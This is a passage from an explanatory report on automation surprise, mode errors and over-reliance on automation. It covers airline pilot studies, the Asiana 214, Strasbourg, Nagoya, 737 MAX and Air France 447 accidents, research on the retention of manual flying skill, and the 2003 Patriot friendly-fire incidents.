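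A questionnaire went to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said there were modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had had trouble may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high. The incidents the pilots described are more useful. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew forgot to change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the crew started the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

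Thirty-eight reports concerned the way the system calculated its vertical path, which pilots found hard to picture. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. These pilots mastered the standard procedures within a few sessions, but mostly as steps to follow, and they struggled when they needed to understand how the parts of the system worked together.

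Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training. The flight included routine tasks, which most of the pilots handled well, and unusual events based on problems that pilots had reported. The researchers also asked questions during quiet stretches.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again, towards take-off thrust, while the crew were trying to stop. Four gave the complete answer, though one of them did not know why the autothrottle had to be disconnected. Later, the researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden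 turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots recalled all three ways of doing it, and seven knew none.

During the final descent, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not record exact times. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to show that something is wrong. Several pilots were also surprised by gaps in their own knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

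The researchers picked events that they expected to cause trouble, so these figures don't show how often pilots make errors in ordinary flying. The pilots also answered the take-off question in words, and some argued afterwards that in a real aircraft they might have felt the throttles moving and held them back. The researchers doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't know that the throttles will move has no reason to keep a hand ready. Even with these limitations, carelessness is unlikely to explain why 16 out of 20 qualified or nearly qualified pilots left out the same step.

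The two researchers later repeated this kind of work on the A320, whose automation can do more on its own. They gathered pilots' reports and ran full simulated flights, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. With such automation, a pilot can err by failing to step in, because the aircraft may carry out a long sequence of actions after a single wrong setting.

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the pilot only partly understands how it works, and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what the automation will do next. They also found that crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements, such as when it flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the mode display. Near the ground, this may leave no time to act.

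### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the approach.

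The aircraft lined up with the runway about 14 nautical miles out, slightly high. Air traffic control asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles out, which made it harder to lose height, and at five miles they were well above the normal path. To descend faster, the trainee captain selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, in preparation for a possible go-around. The aircraft was already lower than that, so the autopilot began to climb.

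About 80 seconds before impact, at roughly 1,600 feet, the captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Both actions made sense for a pilot who was too high. But in this situation, moving the levers to idle switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls airspeed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

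At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots, but its engines were still at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, instead of the 700 or so needed to stay on the right path. Asiana's rules required a go-around if the approach was not stable at this height. The crew continued, and the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet, some 16 seconds before impact, they realised they were low and slow. They began the go-around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away, and its speed fell to about 103 knots.

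The captain told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to bring the speed back up by itself. The instructor also assumed that it was maintaining the speed. The captain's expectation was reasonable for most modes, because the 777's autothrottle normally comes on when the speed drops too low, even if the pilot has left it inactive, but it does not do so in HOLD. The crew would also have needed to know how the autothrottle was affected by the flight directors, which show each pilot where to point the aircraft. They had switched off the captain's flight director but left the instructor's on. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling the speed.

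The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring the airspeed poorly and going around too late. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It also found that fatigue had probably affected the crew. Its recommendations included a review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed, better autothrottle training and work on a clearer low-speed warning. An American government test pilot had already objected to the same autothrottle behaviour while evaluating the newer Boeing 787.

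### Strasbourg and Nagoya

In January 1992, the crew of an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg probably misread a mode they had to choose themselves, unlike the HOLD mode, which came on without the Asiana crew knowing. On the A320, one knob sets either the angle of descent or its rate, depending on the mode. French investigators thought the crew most likely meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in the other mode, which turned the same digits into 3,300 feet per minute, several times faster than intended. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Sarter and Woods note that the spoken instructions for an angle and a rate sound quite different, but the two settings looked almost the same on the display. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate with all its digits.

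At Nagoya in April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 knew which mode they were in but didn't manage to get out of it. The first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode while landing. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but he did not succeed. With the autopilot engaged, he pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. The autopilot counteracted this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to raise the nose. When the crew tried to climb away, the nose rose so steeply that the aircraft stalled and the wings lost most of their lift. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. A clearer mode display might have saved the aircraft at Strasbourg, but the Nagoya crew needed to know how to leave the mode. Seven of the 20 pilots in the simulator could not say how to leave the approach mode.

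### The Boeing 737 MAX

The aircraft in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents had a function that their pilots' manuals did not describe, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous version of the 737. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it used only one sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side.

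On 29 October 2018, that sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstruct what the pilots experienced. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the rest of the flight. Other alerts then indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no sign on the recording that they completed it.

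The pilots raised the flaps, as is normal after take-off, and so armed MCAS without knowing it existed. When it began to push the nose down, the captain corrected this with the electric trim switch under his thumb and ordered the flaps partly out again, which stopped MCAS. The flaps then went back up, although the published transcript contains no discussion of raising them, and MCAS started again. It activated 21 times, and each time the captain brought the nose back up with the thumb switch, but he never told the first officer what he was doing. When he handed over control, the first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

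The pilots' knowledge of older 737s could also mislead them. If the stabiliser on these aircraft starts moving by mistake, pulling back on the column trips a switch that stops the motor. Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, since the right response depended on which system was moving the stabiliser. Unlike the crew at San Francisco, who could have read the mode on their display, the Lion Air crew had no display that named MCAS and no way of knowing that such a mode was possible.

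Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds, correct it with the column and the thumb switch, and use an existing procedure to cut power to the motor if it continued. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor that could cause the movement. The pilots in the test therefore did not face the shaking column and conflicting airspeeds that the Lion Air crew faced before MCAS first activated. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test pilots' responses with all the alerts that a failure would produce. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, while the company's assumption was four.

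A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft the night before. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their success shows that the procedure could work, but assessing safety also requires estimating how often ordinary crews will find it in time.

After the first accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots of this procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same kind of false sensor reading. They too cut power to the motor, but their engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand-turned wheel. Judging by the flight data, they then seem to have restored the power to use the electric trim. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators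 around the world then grounded the MAX. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

### How often pilots are surprised

Automation surprises are more common than such accidents, which are rare. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a later analysis of the same survey, reports that pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, which works out to about one surprise every 110 flights. In 90% of cases, the aircraft never entered an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one pilot reported damage. Each pilot had a surprise serious enough to report about once every one to three years. Surprises were more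 common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

Joris Field's survey of 145 pilots, summarised in Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, gives a similar figure of two cases of mode confusion a year. All these estimates depend on pilots' memory, so they leave out any surprise a pilot never noticed.

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) found 234 surprises in a year of reports that US airline crews had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential and voluntary scheme. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half occurred during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest and air traffic control often changes the plan, compared with 13% in cruise.

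Air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same moment, in 20% of these reports. When the aircraft was off course, controllers noticed first 63% of the time. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered their latest surprise themselves, and none named air traffic control. The results probably differ because the two sources collect different kinds of events. Pilots have more reason to file a report after a controller has caught the aircraft in the wrong place, and are more likely to mention a harmless surprise in a survey than in a report.

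Where Trippe and Mauro could tell what the crew did next, 45% flew manually and 55% used automation to recover, often at the same level as before. Crews that have to fly manually need the skill to do so, and that skill was a central question in the loss of Air France 447.

### Separate causes, separate remedies

Some surprises occur because the pilot has a wrong mental model of how the automation works. Others occur because the pilot understands the system but lacks information about what it is doing now. Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can deal with both.

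The Asiana captain wrongly believed that the autothrottle would always protect his speed, and training could have corrected this. Trippe and Mauro recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, where it gets its data and its targets, and what it does when it reaches a target. Pilots don't need to know the engineering behind it. Such training would help more than another step-by-step procedure, which covers only the situations its author foresaw. But managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little training time for the systems manufacturers were building, and that pilots learned only the basic modes in class and picked up the rest while flying passengers.

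The crew at Strasbourg most likely understood both modes but misjudged which was active. A display that made the difference obvious would have helped them more than extra training. Trippe and Mauro suggest showing pilots where the automation will take the aircraft, so that they can spot a wrong setting before it has any effect. Such a display could also improve training, because pilots who never see what the system is about to do have little chance to discover that they misunderstand it.

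Sensor failures call for changes to the aircraft. Better knowledge of MCAS might have helped the Lion Air crew, but the fault would still have set off many alerts and pushed the nose down near the ground. Comparing two sensors removes much of that danger before the pilots have to do anything. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in cruise, which mode training could not have prevented. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a flight-control computer, and airlines had to modify software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft.

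Air traffic controllers can also help by making fewer late changes to the route, which would leave crews with less to reprogram at the busiest time. Trippe and Mauro found 140 surprises that were set off by a pilot's action, and 73 of them began while the crew was trying to follow a controller's instruction.

### Pilots or design

Those 140 events were 66% of the cases with an identifiable cause. In most of them, the pilot was responding to a controller's instruction or an equipment problem. Only about 39, or 18% of the cases with an identifiable cause, began with a pilot's error and no such prompt. The same data can therefore support a case for better pilots or for better systems, depending on whether the analyst starts from the pilot's response or from what prompted it.

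Woods and Sarter regard these events as failures of coordination between the crew and the machine, rather than as the result of either human error or too much automation. They quote a critic who blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft". The parties to the Asiana investigation disagreed in a similar way. Boeing maintained that the aircraft had worked properly and that the crew should have gone around, while Asiana cited the autothrottle's inconsistent logic and the lack of an adequate warning.

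*Models of Automation Surprise* used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations for these surprises. The first, from Parasuraman and Manzey, is that people trust automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complex and ambiguous situation. Only 38 of 180 pilots (about 21%) named too much trust or complacency as a cause of their latest surprise, and 59% said their trust in the automation had not changed afterwards. The paper interprets these results as support for the second explanation.

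The pilots' low figure for complacency is weaker evidence than it looks, because complacent people may not know that they are complacent. Pilots most often gave system malfunction as the cause, in 63% of cases. The paper treats these answers as a sign that pilots had not understood the system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. If pilots were wrong about the cause that often, their figure for complacency isn't reliable either.

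Investigators openly disagreed about the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS and the false sensor data. The NTSB agreed that these played a central part, but complained that the report included too little about the crew's performance, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. That may be true, and one Lion Air crew did recover. But a manufacturer that relies on pilots as a safeguard has to plan for how most crews will respond under those conditions. Boeing's evidence for those responses came from simulator sessions without the alerts that the accident crews faced.

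## Air France 447 and pilots' manual flying skill

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected less than four and a half minutes earlier. Flying by hand at high altitude, the pilots let the aircraft stall and never recovered it. The two copilots at the controls had never practised what the situation required, so the accident does not prove that automation makes pilots forget how to fly, although people often cite it as proof.

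### From cruise to impact

Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from their data in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

At about 2:02 a.m. universal time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot who was flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring him had 6,547. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the autothrust switched off.

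The flight-control computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft by limiting the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. Without reliable airspeeds, they switched to a set of rules called alternate law, which in this case had no such limit. The aircraft also responded to sideways stick movements in a way the pilots were not used to.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The flying pilot moved his stick almost from one stop to the other to level the wings, and also pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed quickly. The monitoring pilot called out that they had lost the airspeed readings, read some of the failure messages aloud, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

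Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. By this time, the speed-display fault that began the emergency was nearly over. The left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and was correct again before the long stall warning began. The right-hand display was wrong for at most 61 seconds.

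The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute but was still near the altitude at which he had left it. He was out of the loop in Bainbridge's sense and had no time to ask what had happened. None of the three pilots ever said the aircraft was stalling.

The stall warning had become misleading. By design, the system ignored the angle of attack when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

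### Skill, surprise, displays and training

The BEA described the pilot's first stick movements as abrupt and excessive. In alternate law, the aircraft roughly held its vertical flight path without any input, so he needed only gentle corrections to the roll. Thrust was a little low for level flight, and he would soon have had to increase it. The investigators also thought that both copilots understood too little about flying at high altitude, where a steep climb uses up speed very quickly and the margin before a stall is small.

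Surprise explains the pilot's first reaction better than what he did next. Any crew would have been startled by an autopilot disconnecting at night in turbulence, and the investigators found his initial pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. They could not explain with certainty why he kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said he had the impression they had speed.

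The displays gave him some reason to think so. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. Instead, the screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and showed a maximum speed without a minimum. The stall warning had no matching visual signal, and a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning. The flight director disappeared from the display and came back in a mode that called for a climb. If the pilot followed it, he was relying on an aid whose mode had changed without his noticing, as airline crews had done in other accidents.

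Training had not prepared the crew for this situation. A few months earlier, they had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but not at high altitude or with the many messages they now faced. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, and had known the warning was coming. The pilot's full thrust and nose-up attitude resembled the response taught for a stall warning just after take-off, which does not work near an aircraft's maximum altitude.

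The BEA also studied reports from crews in 17 similar events. These crews had rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many had doubted the stall warning. They survived, so failing to diagnose the problem can't by itself explain the crash. Flight 447 differed in its long climb, which left the crew far less time to work out what was wrong.

It is harder to say whether years of using automation caused that climb. The investigators found no high-altitude hand-flying in the copilots' training, and pilots do not normally fly by hand in cruise, so this looks more like never-skilling (never having learned a skill) than deskilling. Other skills may well have faded. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly, and the copilot who was flying had made only 16 landings in 368 hours over the previous six months. But the BEA had no earlier test of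 either copilot's handling to compare with their handling in the accident.

### The criminal case

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame. French courts disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, as AFP reported in *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

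*Crash du Rio-Paris* (Zougmore, 2026) reports that the prosecution had accused Airbus of underestimating the probe failures and telling crews too little about them, and Air France of training its pilots inadequately for iced probes. The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Its presiding judge criticised the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not stand.

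The ruling goes further than the BEA, which listed the pilots' inputs among the events that produced the accident, but the two are compatible. Pilots can handle an aircraft badly because their employer never trained them to fly it in those conditions, and a court may hold the employer responsible.

### What airline pilots retain

Researchers have tested working pilots in simulators to learn whether automation erodes skill in general. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a go-around by hand, first following a flight director and then using only the basic instruments. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out orders but gave no advice.

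The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. On hand-flown approaches, they strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 3 of 96 cases and never missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet. They did worse in the busier go-around, with 14 speed errors in 64 cases. During the arrival, they made more speed and altitude errors by hand than with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 16 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill.

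The researchers then took away the flight management system, so pilots had to navigate from radio beacons and a paper chart, which they had all learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon and fly to it. After that, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

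These pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what should happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The experiment also included three instrument failures, with the automatic warnings switched off. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. In the failure most like that of flight 447, blocked probes made every airspeed display wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speeds until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the others had 4 to 13.

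A pilot may respond correctly by hand to a stall warning and still get another because he has not worked out what is wrong with the instruments. The test was harsher than most real failures, since the pilots had neither the usual alerts nor a helpful colleague, but it shows that hours of smooth hand-flying are poor evidence that someone can handle a failure.

### Does hand control fade too?

Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and finer measurements show more loss of skill. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently (*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*). Casner's team describes the weaknesses in both studies as a degree of "rustiness" that produced few serious errors.

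Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director and measured how far they strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than rank did. Recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience. A long-haul captain may have thousands more hours than a short-haul first officer, but most of those hours are in cruise with the autopilot on, and he lands only a few times a month.

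The results are compatible, because a pilot can become measurably less precise and still stay within safe limits. Precision matters more when those limits are narrow, as they were for Flight 447.

### What these tests show about cause

All three studies tested pilots at one point in time. They can show that pilots who practise less fly worse, or that pilots who rarely navigate by hand do it badly, but not how well the same pilots flew before they began using automation. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in age and fatigue as well as practice. Both groups fly highly automated aircraft, so the gap between them could come from long-haul pilots making fewer landings rather than having more automation.

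Automation might do harm partly by letting pilots' minds wander. Casner and colleagues asked pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the automation was flying and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they stop paying attention.

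That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. A tendency to daydream could also cause errors directly, without any loss of skill over the years.

An older experiment, which Casner's team describes, comes closer to showing cause. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a set standard, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had changed little, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly. The experiment is an imperfect match for airline pilots, who still watch the automation and make some landings. A better one would randomly assign working pilots to do either more or less manual flying for a year and test them before and after.

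### Hand-flying and simulator practice

In the summer of 2009, Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, alternate law and approaches to a stall at high altitude. The BEA recommended that European regulators require pilots to practise handling stalls by hand regularly, and that instructors include surprises in training. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, it has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft has reached an extreme angle or speed. European rules now require upset training too, and pilots training for an airline career do part of it in a real aircraft.

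Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots voluntarily flew without the autopilot at least sometimes, but only two also switched off the flight director. Following a flight director by hand mostly exercises control of the aircraft, the skill they had retained best. To practise the thinking as well, a pilot must work out where the aircraft is and what to do next. Pilots can't practise manual flying at cruising altitude on ordinary flights, so they need a simulator for that.

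Simulator sessions don't guarantee improvement either. Seven of Casner's pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. The BEA made much the same criticism of the training the crew of flight 447 had received. Airliners stall so rarely that even a large improvement from the newer courses could take many years to show up in accident records.

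### Skill and the accident record

Flying became far safer while cockpits became more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that passengers' worldwide risk of dying per boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings contributed to this improvement, so it can't all be attributed to automation. But if automation has eroded pilots' skills, the resulting accidents have been too few to reverse the trend.

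This doesn't prove that skills have survived, because automation can prevent many accidents on ordinary flights and still leave crews less able to cope on the rare flight when it disconnects. An airline that gave up its autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would probably lose more lives than it saved. It can instead pay for more practice without autopilots, some of which need not be expensive. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that simulators running on ordinary computers can help maintain the mental skills, which the pilots in their study most needed to practise.

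## Patriot missile crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board. Patriot crews had a minute or less to judge whether the system's computer had made a mistake. The computer was still running, whereas the automation on flight 447 had switched itself off and left the pilots to take over.

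### How Patriot identifies and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer follows each object the radar detects, known as a track, and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the computer uses the track's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because the aircraft can be an enemy, its transponder can be broken or the battery can lack the right codes.

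In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it launches missiles unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, suggested that Patriot's software handled ambiguous cases too poorly for automatic use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave too little time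 for people to do every step themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for an IFF response, got none and fired.

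The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

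The crew's IFF check added little, since the computer had already classified the track as a missile partly for lack of an IFF response. A useful check needed other information, and battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could also have waited, and according to the inquiry the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar, and waiting could have killed them.

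The Ministry of Defence found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. The crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

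This was over-reliance only in a limited sense. The crew could perhaps have discovered the computer's error, but only by taking a risk their instructors had taught them not to take.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries put their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, a missile track appeared, and the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Airline crews make the same kind of mode error, but here the officer who gave the order was in a different place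 from the computer that fired.

Central Command's public summary of the same event does not mention the mode. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery did the same and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

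The two accounts also disagree about what was on the radar. In Central Command's version, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile then found the F/A-18 nearby with its own seeker. If Hawley is right, the agreement between batteries was even weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, since interference can affect more than one radar. Even in the official account, the operators were not checking independently, because each had heard that others saw a missile. Pairs of students in the laboratory did no better than individuals at catching an aid's errors, perhaps for similar reasons.

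An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said the investigation had found that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Defense Science Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".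 Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting.

The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles partly explains that last finding. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same computer's warnings would almost always be right. Crews who had learned to trust it for that kind of attack were poorly prepared for the 2003 campaign.

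The board recommended fixing IFF, improving the exchange of information and giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley, whom the Army asked to study the incidents in 2004, is less confident that giving operators more control would work. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can supervise a system that rarely requires them to act, and he quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but it later reduced its crews' training and experience. Much of the remaining training was rote drills.

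After 2003, the Army added checks to the launch process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short, that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He knows the system unusually well, but he is defending a warning he gave long before. Neither he nor the board measured how often crews checked a track before the war, so they inferred complacency from the training, the doctrine and two accidents.

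### The Navy's Aegis system

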